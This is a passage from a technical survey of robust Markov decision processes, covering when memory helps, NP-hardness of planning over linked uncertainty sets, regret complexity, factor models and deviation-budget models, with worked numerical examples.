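The first parcel arrives with probability t(1 − t), and the courier has no influence on that. A stationary policy for the second parcel can do no better than a coin toss between the bridges, which succeeds half the time. The total is 0.5 + t(1 − t), or 0.66 in the worst case. But the first trip is informative. If the courier got across the first bridge, t is more likely to be high, and if not, it is more likely to be low. Suppose the courier uses the first bridge again if it was passable the first time and the second bridge otherwise. The second parcel then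 arrives with probability t² + (1 − t)², and the total is

t(1 − t) + t² + (1 − t)² = 1 − t(1 − t),

which is lowest at t = 0.5, where it equals 0.75. No policy can guarantee more, because at t = 0.5 both bridges are equally good and even a courier who knew t would expect only 0.75.

| Adversary | Best stationary policy | Best policy with memory |
|---|---|---|
| static, one t throughout | 0.66 | 0.75 |
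| sees the state (s-rectangular extension) | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| sees the state and the action (sa-rectangular extension) | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The rectangular extensions lower the worst case of the first delivery from 0.16 to 0.04 and make its outcome useless as evidence about the second delivery. Policies trained to adapt to a robot's actual friction rely on this kind of evidence.

Grand-Clément and colleagues show that some stationary policy is optimal among all policies, including those that use memory, if the planner's best guarantee from a stationary policy would be the same when the adversary had to move first. The courier's problem does not meet this condition, since a courier who knew t could guarantee 0.75 and the best stationary policy guarantees only 0.66.

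Iyengar also made a stronger claim, quoted in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, that stationary policies are not optimal against a static adversary. This is too strong as a statement about worst-case return on compact sa-rectangular sets, because Grand-Clément proves that some stationary policy is optimal there. A policy that learns may still achieve a higher return than the robust stationary policy when the true kernel is milder than the worst one, but its guarantee is no higher.

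Memory also adds computation, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Discounting limits how much history matters. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, a policy can use its full history for 44 steps, act in a fixed way from then on, and still come within 0.1 of the best guarantee. But even with two actions and two possible next states, 44 steps allow far too many histories to list.

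### When the best policy depends on the start

In an ordinary MDP, one policy is optimal from every state, so the planner doesn't need to know where a run will begin. The same is true for compact convex s-rectangular sets. Grand-Clément calls a policy uniformly optimal if it is optimal for every starting distribution. With a linked set, there may be no such policy, even among policies with memory.

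The example that proves this has two states, s₀ and s₁, which share a parameter p between 0 and 1. The discount factor is zero, so only the first reward counts. In s₀ the better action earns 1 − p on average. In s₁ the planner can choose a safe action that earns 0 or a risky one that earns 2p − 1 on average, which is between −1 and 1 depending on p.

If the run starts in s₁, the adversary would answer the bet with p = 0, and the planner should always play safe. Now suppose the run is equally likely to start in either state. Always playing safe in s₁ gives an average of (1 − p)/2, which is zero at p = 1. Taking the bet half the time gives

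½(1 − p) + ½ × ½(2p − 1) = ¼

for every p. The bet works as a hedge, because it pays when p is high, which is when s₀ pays little. But the same policy has a worst case of −0.5 if the run is certain to start in s₁, so no single policy is optimal for both starting distributions.

The rectangular extension gives each state its own p, so the bet no longer works as a hedge and can fail even when s₀ yields nothing. The rectangular planner therefore always chooses the safe action in s₁. Under the linked set, that policy still guarantees only zero, while another policy guarantees 0.25.

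Replanning during a run can have the same effect. Suppose a planner chooses the half-and-half policy, sees that the run has started in s₁ and solves the problem again from there. The planner would then switch to playing safe. But if the planner replans this way in every run, the guarantee averaged over both starts drops from 0.25 to zero. Dynamic programming has the same difficulty, since it chooses the action in each state as if the run started there.

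If the starting state is known in advance, a policy with memory can store the best plan for each possible starting state and follow the one that applies. This gives the best guarantee for each starting state separately, but not for every random mixture of them. Grand-Clément also proves a converse for compact convex sets with at least two states and two actions. If a uniformly optimal policy exists for every choice of rewards and discount factor, the set must be s-rectangular. For a linked set, the optimal policy can therefore depend on the starting distribution. A route plan that is optimal when a robot starts at the loading bay may no longer be optimal if half of its runs begin at the charging station.

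## How hard is robust planning when errors are linked?

Dynamic programming can miss the true worst case over a linked set, and there is strong evidence that no method can find it quickly for every linked set, because the problem is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem, meaning one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Ou and Bi credit the first proofs of NP-hardness for robust MDPs to Bagnell and colleagues in 2001 and to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem in 2013.

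The difficulty depends on whether the planner wants to evaluate a fixed policy, find the best policy, or find an ε-optimal one, whose worst-case return is within ε of the best. It also depends on the precision required. Some proofs show only that it is hard to decide exactly whether a return reaches a threshold, so an approximate answer might still be easy to compute.

### Evaluating a fixed policy

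Grand-Clément presents a proof adapted from one by Joel Goh and coauthors. It uses the problem of deciding whether a graph with one-way arrows between its nodes has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every node exactly once. This problem is NP-hard. The proof works by reduction, which here means converting any graph into a policy evaluation problem whose answer shows whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. A fast way to evaluate policies would therefore give a fast way to solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

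The n nodes of the graph become the states of an MDP with a single action, so the planner has nothing to decide. The process starts in state s₀ and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is there and 0 elsewhere. The uncertainty set contains every doubly stochastic kernel that allows transitions only along the graph's arrows. Doubly stochastic means that each column of the transition matrix sums to 1, as each row does in any kernel. The column condition links the states, because if one state moves to a node with probability 1, no other state can move there.

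The adversary wants to keep the process away from s₀. Let τ be the number of steps until the first return. After a return the process starts afresh, so R = 1 + E[γ^τ]R, where E stands for the expected value, and therefore

R = 1 / (1 − E[γ^τ]).

The column condition limits how long the adversary can delay the return. Under a doubly stochastic kernel, the process spends the same long-run share of its time in every state that it can reach from s₀. If there are m such states, each gets a share of 1/m, and the average return time is m, which is at most n. By Jensen's inequality, the average of γ^τ is at least γ raised to the average of τ. Hence E[γ^τ] ≥ γ^m ≥ γⁿ, and no kernel in the set can push the return below

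1 / (1 − γⁿ).

To reach this bound, the process must return after exactly n steps every time, since any variation in τ would raise the average of γ^τ. If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, the kernel that follows it does this. Conversely, a kernel that reaches the bound may move at random, but because it is doubly stochastic, Birkhoff's theorem shows that it is a weighted average of permutations, which are kernels that give each state exactly one successor and one predecessor. A permutation divides the states into separate loops. If the loop through s₀ were shorter than n in any of these permutations, the process would have some chance of following it and returning early. The loop must therefore pass through all n nodes, which makes it a Hamiltonian cycle.

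For example, suppose there are four states with arrows between all of them, including from each state to itself, and γ = 0.9.

| Kernel | Steps until return to s₀ | Return |
|---|---|---|
| a cycle through all four states | always 4 | 2.91 |
| a uniformly random next state | 4 on average | 3.25 |
| a loop of three states, the fourth on its own | always 3 | 3.69 |
| two loops of two states | always 2 | 5.26 |

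The rectangular extension of this set has a worst case of 1. It lets the adversary move the process from s₀ to a second state and keep it there permanently, although no doubly stochastic kernel allows that. Robust value iteration finds this lower bound quickly. The reduction shows that finding the correct value of the linked problem is hard, even though linear constraints describe the set completely.

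The proof applies only to exact evaluation. With γ = 0.9 and 100 nodes, a loop that misses one node has a return only about 0.000003 above the bound, so a method accurate to 0.001 could not settle the puzzle. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem for the stronger result that even approximate evaluation is NP-hard when the transition set is unrestricted.

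### One distribution shared by every state

Evaluation can be hard even if every state has the same next-state distribution. Grand-Clément proves this with the Clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k nodes that are all adjacent to one another.

The states are again the nodes, plus a separate starting state, and there is one action. From every state, the next state is drawn at random from the same unknown distribution p over the nodes. A move between adjacent nodes earns 0, while a move between non-adjacent nodes, or from a node to itself, earns 1. The first move, out of the starting state, earns 0. Each later move is between two independent draws from p, so its expected reward is the probability that the two draws are not adjacent. With γ = ½, the discount weights on these later moves are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, which add up to 1, so the expected return equals that probability.

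The adversary therefore chooses a distribution p that makes two draws as likely as possible to be adjacent. If it spreads p evenly over a clique of k nodes, the draws are non-adjacent only when both are the same node, which has probability 1/k. The Motzkin–Straus theorem shows that no distribution does better than an even spread over the largest clique. The worst-case return is therefore exactly 1 divided by the size of the largest clique, so computing the return also gives that size.

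In a graph with four nodes, suppose A, B and C are all adjacent to one another and D is adjacent only to A. Spreading p over A, B and C gives a return of 1/3, while spreading it over all four nodes gives 1/2. One can check every group of nodes by hand in a graph this small, but the number of groups doubles with each extra node.

This reduction also limits approximation. Graphs whose largest cliques have k − 1 and k nodes give returns that differ by 1/(k(k − 1)), so evaluating the return with an error ε well below 1/k² would be enough to distinguish them. Unless every NP problem has a fast algorithm, no method can therefore run in time polynomial in both the size of the model and 1/ε. The reduction does not rule out a fast method for a fixed, coarse tolerance. For instance, an error of 0.01 is too large to distinguish a largest clique of 11 nodes from one of 12.

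The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state. If they depend only on the current state and action, the adversary's best choice in every state is a p that puts more probability on low-value states. A single distribution is then worst for all states at once, which makes evaluation easy.

Evaluation can also be NP-hard when rewards and transitions are linked, even within a single state. In another of Grand-Clément's reductions from Clique, only one state is uncertain, so the set is s-rectangular, but the rewards for leaving that state vary together with the transition probabilities, and the expected reward multiplies the two. Grand-Clément credits OpenAI's ChatGPT with finding both Clique proofs.

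These reductions have only one action, so the best policy is obvious and the hard part is computing what it guarantees. Adding one choice makes the decision hard as well. Suppose the planner can first choose between the process and a safe payment between 1/k and 1/(k − 1). The safe payment is better exactly when the graph has a clique of k nodes.

### Finding the best policy against two kernels

If the uncertainty set contains only two kernels, evaluating a stationary policy is easy, since one can solve the ordinary Bellman equations for each kernel and take the worse result. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) shows that finding the best policy can still be NP-hard. The paper considers a static adversary, tasks with a fixed number of steps, and memoryless policies, which choose actions based only on the step and the current state.

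The reduction starts from the set partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For each number w on the list, the planner chooses action 0 or action 1. Under the first kernel, action 0 costs w and action 1 costs nothing. Under the second kernel, these costs are swapped. A deterministic policy therefore sorts the numbers into two groups. Its total cost is the sum of the numbers assigned action 0 under the first kernel, and the sum of those assigned action 1 under the second. The worst-case cost is the larger of these sums, which equals half the total of the list exactly when the two sums are equal.

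With the numbers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the planner can choose action 0 for 7 and 8 and action 1 for the rest, which gives a cost of 15 under either kernel. No deterministic policy has a lower worst-case cost, because the two costs always add up to 30.

A planner who may randomize can avoid this puzzle by tossing a coin at every step, which gives an expected cost of 15 whether or not the numbers balance. Li therefore adds a second choice to each step that makes randomizing costly. Let a be the probability of going left at the first choice and b the probability of going left at the second. The expected costs of the step are

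a(w + b) under the first kernel and (1 − a)(w + 1 − b) under the second.

They add up to w + ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). The extra cost beyond w is zero only if the policy always goes left and then right, or always goes right and then left. For the five numbers above, tossing a fair coin at every choice now costs 16.25 under each kernel, while the balanced split still costs 15. In general, the planner can reach half the total only if an equal split exists, so finding the best randomized policy is also NP-hard.

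Earlier reductions, from the problem of satisfying a logical formula, used a number of kernels that grew with the formula. Li's result shows that two kernels are enough to make the problem hard, but it applies only to exact optimization. The partition problem is hard only when the numbers are very large, because with small numbers one can list, in time proportional to the total, all the sums that groups can reach. A near-equal split is often good enough in practice, and the proof does not show that finding a policy within 1 percent of the best is hard.

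Memory would make these particular problems easy because the first outcome reveals which kernel is true, as in the three-state example. But Grand-Clément reports that finding the best history-dependent policy against two kernels is also NP-hard in general. Finding the policy with the highest average return over two kernels is NP-hard too, so replacing the worst case with an average does not make the problem tractable.

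### Finding a nearly best policy

Planners rarely need an exact optimum, so hardness of approximation matters more in practice. Kitamura and colleagues proved that finding an ε-optimal stationary policy can be NP-hard when the uncertainty set is a finite list of kernels. Evaluating a policy is easy in this case, because one can check the kernels one by one. The difficulty is in searching over policies, where gradient methods can also get stuck.

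The second result concerns uncertainty sets with finitely many options for the transitions and costs, where the transitions are sa-rectangular and only the costs are linked. This case covers some planning problems with safety constraints. Dynamic programming handles the rectangular transitions on their own, and linear programming can handle linked costs when the transitions are known. When both are uncertain, finding an ε-optimal policy can be NP-hard.

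A hardness proof that held only for an exponentially small tolerance ε would have little practical meaning. Kitamura and colleagues use the second result to rule out, unless P = NP, a condition under which a gradient method would succeed in time polynomial in the model's size and 1/ε. That argument works only if the problem is hard at tolerances where 1/ε is at most polynomial in the model's size. The second result is therefore stronger than Li's in this respect, although it allows more than two kernels.

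For rectangular sets, by contrast, Kitamura and colleagues note that one can find an ε-optimal policy in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, the length of the set's description, 1/(1 − γ) and log(1/ε). Because of the logarithm, each extra digit of accuracy adds only modest work.

### Exact answers for rectangular sets

Even a rectangular problem can be hard to solve exactly. Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studied uncertainty sets that are polytopes, which are bounded regions defined by finitely many linear inequalities. They asked whether some policy has a worst-case return of at least a given number κ.

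For sa-rectangular polytopes, a linear program evaluates a fixed policy exactly in polynomial time. The threshold question is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Here a proposed solution is a deterministic policy, written as a list of actions. If the discount factor is fixed, robust policy iteration also finds the best policy in polynomial time.

If the discount factor is part of the input and may be arbitrarily close to 1, the threshold question is at least as hard as deciding who wins a parity game, a two-player game on a graph. Whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open question. Being at least as hard as parity games is much weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, because parity games are in both NP and coNP (the class of problems where a "no" answer is quick to check), and known algorithms for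 them take only slightly longer than polynomial time.

The best policies for s-rectangular polytopes may need irrational probabilities, so one cannot always write a candidate policy as a list of fractions and check it. Suilen and Pérez instead express the threshold question as a statement about real numbers. This places it in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. The true difficulty could be lower, since this result gives only an upper limit.

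The problem's difficulty also depends on how the input describes the set. If the input lists the corners of each polytope, the threshold question for sa-rectangular sets is in both NP and coNP. But software usually takes inequalities, and a few inequalities can describe a polytope with a huge number of corners. For example, a box in 30 dimensions needs 60 inequalities and has more than a billion corners. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of corners may therefore take time exponential in the length of the inequality description.

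### Minimizing regret

The kernel with the lowest return is often one in which every policy does badly, and it may be of little use for choosing between policies. A policy's robust regret is the largest difference, across all kernels in the set, between the return of the best policy for that kernel and the policy's own return. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) studies the complexity of robust regret for both single policies and portfolios, which are sets of policies prepared in advance so that the system can select one during operation.

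The motivating example is an actuator with an unknown slip level p between 0 and 1. The planner picks a calibration c from the multiples of 1/8, and the actuator succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². The best single calibration is ½, which has a worst-case regret of ¼, reached when p is 0 or 1. A portfolio of 0, ½ and 1 reduces this to 1/16, and adding ¼ and ¾ reduces it to 1/64. These figures assume that the system always selects the best member of the portfolio for the true p.

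Regret can be hard to compute even for an sa-rectangular set, because it compares two policies under the same kernel. The adversary chooses a kernel to make one policy do well and the other badly. If both policies use the same uncertain transitions, these aims can conflict, and choosing the worst transitions state by state no longer works.

Engelen and colleagues show this with a reduction from a logic problem. The problem uses a formula made of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions on true-or-false variables to hold. The same variable usually appears in several clauses, and rectangularity lets the adversary give each appearance its own value. One policy checks whether every clause holds with these local values. The other picks a variable at random and checks whether all its appearances agree. With suitable rewards, the difference between the two policies' returns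 reaches 2 only if both checks always pass, which requires a consistent solution to the formula. Comparing the policies therefore links states that the uncertainty set treats as independent.

If the formula has no solution, the difference is at most 2 − 1/n, where n is the number of variables. An approximation with an error well below 1/n would show whether the formula has a solution, so moderately accurate comparisons are also hard.

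The exact classification uses two further classes. ∀ℝ contains the problems that amount to deciding whether a polynomial formula holds for all real values of its variables. ∃∀ℝ contains those that amount to deciding whether one group of variables can be given real values that make the formula hold for all real values of the rest. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

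| Exact task | Linked polytopes | sa-rectangular polytopes |
|---|---|---|
| check that one policy's regret is at most t | ∀ℝ-complete | coNP-hard, in ∀ℝ |
| check that a portfolio's regret is at most t | ∀ℝ-complete | ∀ℝ-complete |
| find one randomized policy with regret at most t | ∀ℝ-hard, in ∃∀ℝ | NP-hard and coNP-hard, in ∃∀ℝ |
| find such a portfolio of at most k policies | ∃∀ℝ-complete | hard even for k = 1, exact class open |

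All these tasks are in PSPACE. The single-policy tasks for sa-rectangular sets are also at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots, the same problem that limited exact answers for L2 sets. Square roots appear when a policy can return to the same uncertain transition. In a small example from Engelen and colleagues, the difference between two policies is x(1 − x)/(4 − x), where x is an unknown probability. The difference is zero at both ends of the range and largest at x = 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54, so checking only the extreme kernels would miss the worst case.

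The hardness proof for linked polytopes encodes polynomials in an MDP's transitions. A chain of uncertain steps succeeds with a probability equal to the product of the steps' probabilities, just as the two-bridge route succeeded with probability t(1 − t). An MDP that branches at random into several such chains, with suitable rewards at their ends, can have a return equal to any given polynomial. Engelen and colleagues compare a policy that runs through these chains with one that always earns zero, which is equivalent to deciding whether the polynomial is ever positive. Since the second policy contributes nothing, the same construction with the rewards negated is a policy evaluation problem, so exact evaluation over linked polytopes is also ∀ℝ-hard.

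### Easy cases of a hard problem

Unless P = NP, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem is both fast and correct on every instance. This worst-case result doesn't show how common the hard instances are or whether a particular robot's model is one of them. Engelen and colleagues take advantage of this by dividing the uncertainty set into cells, computing a policy for each cell, and testing every policy on all the cells. They then group the policies by their regret to form a small portfolio.

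The number of unknowns often matters more than the number of states they affect. In the Clique reduction, one distribution governs every state, but it has a separate probability for each node, so the number of unknowns grows with the graph. The warehouse robot with a shared skid rate has one unknown, however many corners the warehouse has.

One can evaluate a fixed stationary policy for that robot by trying many skid rates. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the rewards depend only on the current state and action and lie between 0 and 1. The values of any two states then differ by at most 10. Changing the skid rate by h moves a probability of h from one next state to another at each corner, which changes the return by at most 0.9 × 10 × h = 9h per visit to a corner and 90h over the whole run. If one divides the range from 2 to 20 percent into 81 equal intervals and tests the midpoint of each, every rate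 is within 1/900 of a tested one, so the lowest of the 81 returns is within 0.1 of the true worst case.

Each test is an ordinary policy evaluation, which takes a fraction of a second for a small model. With six independent parameters, such as friction, payload and motor delay, the same grid would need at least 81⁶ tests, or about 280 billion.

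## Which linked models can still be solved by dynamic programming?

Testing a grid of parameter values becomes impractical beyond a few parameters, whereas dynamic programming works with thousands of states. But robust value iteration is correct for a linked set only if its worst case matches that of its rectangular extension. Grand-Clément and colleagues found an exact test for this, and some linked models pass a weaker version of it.

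### One kernel that is worst for every state

To update the value of state s, the robust Bellman equation looks for the transitions out of s that minimize a weighted sum of probabilities. The weights combine the policy, the rewards and the values of the next states. If V(s, a, s′) is the weight on P(s, a, s′), the quantity to minimize over the kernels P in U is

f(s, P) = sum over a and s′ of V(s, a, s′) × P(s, a, s′).

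There is one such problem for each state. The set U has the simultaneous solvability property if, whatever the weights, a single kernel in U solves all of them:

for every V there is a P* in U such that f(s, P*) = min over P in U of f(s, P), for all s.

The two-bridge route fails this test because the two bridges have different worst values of t.

For compact sets, Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the property holds exactly when dynamic programming gives the correct worst case for every stationary policy, reward function, discount factor and starting distribution. Suppose the property holds, and let u be the values that solve the robust Bellman equation for a policy π. Setting V(s, a, s′) = π(s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γu(s′)] makes f(s, P) the expression that this equation minimizes. One kernel P* attains the minimum in every state, so u solves the ordinary Bellman equation for P* and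 is the value function of π under P*. No kernel in U can give any state a value below u, so P* is the worst kernel in U.

To prove the converse, we can use any V as the reward function, set γ = 0 and have the policy choose all actions with equal probability. The value of state s is then f(s, P) divided by the number of actions. If runs are equally likely to start in any state, dynamic programming gives the average of the states' separate minima. This is correct only if a single kernel in U attains all the minima.

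Among compact convex sets, only the s-rectangular ones have the property. If we choose a corner of U(s) for each state s, and weights that make that corner the only minimizer, then the property guarantees that some kernel in U minimizes every state's objective under these weights. Each minimizer is unique, so this kernel consists of the chosen corners. U therefore contains every combination of corners and, by convexity, everything between them, so it is the full product of the sets U(s). A limiting argument covers the corners of curved sets that no weights single out.

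The conclusion fails without convexity, and the earlier five-point set, a square's corners and centre, is a counterexample. Grand-Clément points out that the property constrains only the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. A compact set has the property exactly when its convex hull is s-rectangular, so nonconvex sets like this one still have the same worst case as a rectangular set.

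The same results hold for sa-rectangular sets, with one minimization for each state-action pair. Grand-Clément also proves a converse for compact sets in models with at least two states and two actions. If, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, then the convex hull of the set must be sa-rectangular. The proof uses a state where two or more actions have conflicting worst kernels. With suitable rewards, each of these actions alone guarantees zero, while an even mixture of them guarantees more than zero, as in the three-state example.

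All these theorems require dynamic programming to work for every possible reward function. An application has only one, and if rewards are modestly restricted, dynamic programming also works for some linked sets.

### Transitions built from shared factors

The best-known of these is the factor model. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, write each row of the kernel as a mixture of r distributions over next states:

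P(s, a) = u₁(s, a)w₁ + u₂(s, a)w₂ + … + uᵣ(s, a)wᵣ.

The weights uᵢ(s, a) are known, nonnegative and add up to 1. The factors wᵢ are uncertain, and each lies in its own set Wᵢ. The uncertainty set is r-rectangular if the factors vary independently, meaning that any combination of members from these sets can occur. Two states that put weight on the same factor have linked transitions. In the simplest case there is one factor and one action, so every state has the same unknown next-state distribution.

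The model is tractable because its factors are independent. If the factors could constrain one another, every uncertainty set would be a factor model, because one can give each state-action pair its own factor. The same construction shows that every sa-rectangular set is r-rectangular.

Healthcare motivated the model. Goyal and Grand-Clement argue that a patient's genetics, demographics and physiology influence the transitions out of every health state, so errors in different states are likely to be related. Joel Goh and coauthors had already used the model to compare screening guidelines for colorectal cancer, which only required evaluating fixed policies, and Goyal and Grand-Clement showed how to find the best policy.

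Each round of their value iteration has two steps. The first finds the worst version of each factor, given the current values v:

bᵢ = min over wᵢ in Wᵢ of [ sum over s′ of wᵢ(s′)v(s′) ].

The second updates every state using these r numbers:

new v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × (u₁(s, a)b₁ + … + uᵣ(s, a)bᵣ) ].

The iteration converges to the correct worst-case value, and some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. The reward r(s, a) must not depend on the next state.

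### Why the links do not change the worst case

The formula for bᵢ contains neither s nor a, so the worst version of factor i is the same in every state. Because the factors vary independently, their worst versions can be combined into one kernel that belongs to the set and is the worst for every state-action pair at once. An adversary choosing from the full sa-rectangular extension could therefore do no better in any state. Grand-Clément uses this argument to prove that every stationary policy has the same worst case over a compact r-rectangular set as over its sa-rectangular extension. The two sets also have the same deterministic policies that are optimal from every starting state.

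For example, suppose a van leaves from one of two depots, chosen by a coin toss. From either depot it reaches the north yard with probability p and the south yard otherwise, where p is between 0.2 and 0.8. If reaching the north yard is worth 10 and reaching the south yard nothing, then p = 0.2 is worst for both depots. The expected reward is then 2, and giving each depot its own p does not lower it.

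Now suppose the first depot earns 10 when its van reaches the north yard, and the second depot earns 10 when its van reaches the south yard. The average reward is ½ × 10p + ½ × 10(1 − p) = 5 for every p, while the rectangular extension still gives 2. Rewards now depend on where the trip starts and where it ends, so the worse yard is different for each depot. Splitting each yard into two states, according to where the van came from, would make the rewards depend only on the current state, but the depots would then have different possible next states and could not share a factor.

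The model is narrow because each factor is a distribution over particular destinations, so states can share a factor only if they can lead to the same places. No choice of independent factors can represent the two-bridge route, for example, because even when its success is rewarded in the final state, its rectangular extension has a lower worst case than the original model. Nor can they represent the warehouse robot's shared skid rate, because skids at different corners leave the robot in different places. Different corners would need separate factors that vary together, which r-rectangularity forbids.

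Grand-Clément and colleagues found a weaker version of simultaneous solvability that is necessary and sufficient when rewards ignore the next state. It requires a single worst kernel only when all states attach the same values to the possible next states. Several extensions of the factor model pass:

- In a mixed set, some states have s-rectangular uncertainty and the others share factors. This suits a planner who thinks that a common cause affects only part of the model.
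- In a generalized rectangular set, the weights are uncertain too, but vary independently across states. The adversary can pick the worst factors first, which are the same for every state, and then the worst weights in each state.

For both, policy evaluation gives the same result as on the s-rectangular extension. If the weights also vary independently across actions, the result is the same as on the sa-rectangular extension. But multiplying uncertain weights by uncertain factors can make a generalized set nonconvex, and a history-dependent policy may then do better than any stationary one.

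In 2024, Yang Hu and coauthors proposed a related low-rank model, the (ξ, η)-rectangular model. It also lets weights and factors vary, but limits the combined deviation across factors, so a large error in one leaves less room for errors in the others. Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that this limit puts the model outside the generalized rectangular family. Hu and coauthors studied how much computation worst-case updates require over a finite number of steps, but did not examine the properties of optimal policies.

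### Are factor models less conservative?

Goyal and Grand-Clement tested their model on a small treatment problem with five health states, a state for death and three drug doses. Lower doses earn a higher reward per step because they are less invasive, and death earns none. The discount factor γ is 0.95. A factorization algorithm found eight factors whose mixtures match the nominal probabilities to within about 0.005, and a ninth factor represents death. Each probability in a factor may deviate by up to τ, and the deviations within a factor may total at most √6 × τ, or about 2.4τ.

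For comparison, they built an s-rectangular set directly around the nominal kernel. This set also lets each probability deviate by up to τ, but it limits the total deviation across all three doses in a state to √18 × τ, or about 4.2τ. The rewards below are scaled so that the ordinary optimal policy earns 100 on the nominal model.

| Policy | Evaluated on | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.07 | τ = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
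| ordinary | worst case, factor set | 50.26 | 41.74 | 35.63 |
| ordinary | worst case, s-rectangular set | 45.75 | 37.37 | 31.51 |
| robust for the factor set | worst case, factor set | 50.26 | 42.29 | 36.56 |
| robust for the s-rectangular set | worst case, s-rectangular set | 52.09 | 44.39 | 38.69 |
| robust for the factor set | nominal model | 100.00 | 92.92 | 92.92 |
| robust for the s-rectangular set | nominal model | 91.48 | 91.35 | 89.56 |

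The ordinary policy's worst case is about four points higher on the factor set than on the s-rectangular set. But when a policy is optimized for each set, the s-rectangular set gives the higher guarantee at every τ. The s-rectangular set therefore does not contain the factor set, since enlarging a set never improves its guarantee.

The rewards in this experiment depend only on the health state and the dose, so the equivalence with the sa-rectangular extension applies. If Goyal and Grand-Clement had used the factor set's own extension as the baseline, the ordinary policy would have scored 50.26, 41.74 and 35.63 on both sets. The four-point difference therefore comes entirely from how much each set lets individual transitions deviate, not from the links between states.

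Optimizing may have helped so much more on the s-rectangular set because the ordinary policy always gives the same dose in a given state. The s-rectangular adversary can therefore use its whole budget of 4.2τ on the transitions for that dose, while in the factor set those transitions can deviate by at most 2.4τ in total. A policy that randomizes over doses would force the s-rectangular adversary to spread its budget across them.

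Goyal and Grand-Clement also drew 10,000 random kernels around the nominal one. At τ = 0.05, with perturbations of the same low rank as the factor model, the factor-robust policy averaged 98.66 and the s-rectangular one 90.16. With unrestricted perturbations, the averages were 82.08 and 74.52. The factor-robust policy also did better at the larger values of τ. These results are useful evidence about average performance, but they don't measure a guarantee. At τ = 0.05, the factor-robust policy had the same nominal and worst-case reward as the ordinary policy, so it may have done better there simply because it barely hedged. In a second experiment, on when to repair a machine, the factor-robust policy was identical to the ordinary policy at every τ tested.

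In the journal version of their paper, Goyal and Grand-Clément call the factor model "significantly less conservative than prior approaches". Grand-Clément and colleagues later concluded that linked sets compatible with dynamic programming do not give "a genuinely distinct assessment of policy performance". The first statement is based on comparing a factor set with a separate s-rectangular set that has the same τ, while the second is based on comparing a factor set with its own rectangular extension, so that only the links differ.

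The second comparison is the right one for judging whether the links improve a guarantee, and for these models they don't. A factor model may still be more realistic and help in choosing the size of the set. Suppose five health states share one factor, and each has 100 recorded transitions from it. Pooling all 500 divides the standard error by √5, or about 2.2, compared with estimating each state separately. The rectangular extension keeps these narrower ranges, so a planner can estimate them using the factors and then solve an ordinary rectangular problem. Grand-Clément and colleagues accept that linked sets are relevant for quantifying uncertainty, but recommend looking for new models among sets that dynamic programming cannot handle and other methods can.

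Their theorem concerns only the usual robust Bellman equation. It doesn't rule out a different dynamic program with more states.

### Deviation budgets

The "lightning does not strike twice" model uses this option. The planner has a nominal kernel and a rectangular set of possible deviations from it, and assumes the adversary can deviate at most k times during a run. This limit links the states, since a deviation in one leaves fewer for the others.

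Suppose the warehouse robot normally skids on 5 percent of turns, a deviation raises this to 20 percent at one corner, and each skid adds a minute of delay. On a route with forty corners, the rectangular worst case is an expected delay of 8 minutes. With a budget of three deviations, the worst case is 37 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.20 = 2.45 minutes. However, a greasy floor that affected every corner would exceed this budget.

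To solve the model, one adds the number of deviations used so far, j, to the state. With S original states there are S(k + 1) enlarged ones. For j below k, the update is

v(s, j) = max over a of the smaller of
- the value of action a under the nominal transitions, continuing from v(·, j), and
- its lowest value under a deviation, continuing from v(·, j + 1).

When j reaches k, the adversary must use the nominal transitions, which leaves an ordinary MDP. The budget no longer links the enlarged states, because each one includes the amount left. Grand-Clément describes the result as a game in which the planner and the adversary take turns, both knowing the state and j. The optimal policy can depend on j, so the planner may choose different actions on two visits to the same original state.

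For example, a courier has to deliver a parcel worth 1 and then a parcel worth 2, and the adversary can deviate once. The first parcel has to go over a bridge, where it arrives with probability 0.9, or 0.5 if the adversary deviates. The second can go over the same bridge or take a detour, where it arrives with probability 0.8 whatever the adversary does.

| Parcel | Deviation | Bridge, worst case | Detour | Value |
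|---|---|---|---|---|
| second | already used | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| second | still available | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| first | still available | smaller of 0.5 + 1.8 and 0.9 + 1.6 | – | 2.3 |

The courier uses the bridge for the second parcel if the deviation has already happened, and the detour if it hasn't. This guarantees 2.3, compared with 2.1 if the adversary can deviate both times.

The plan only works if the courier knows whether the adversary has deviated. Grand-Clément stresses that this is a significant departure from the usual robust MDP, in which the planner sees the states and actions but not the probabilities behind them. A lost first parcel could result from a deviation or from bad luck. A courier who sees only whether the parcel arrived can guarantee at most about 2.24, which is less than the figure of 2.3. They achieve this by using the bridge for the second parcel whenever the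 first is lost, and with probability 3/8 when the first arrives.

In some applications the assumption is reasonable. A weather service might announce every storm, or a deviation might be detected immediately because it leads to a state that the nominal model rules out. A small change in a skid rate would not be detected in either way.

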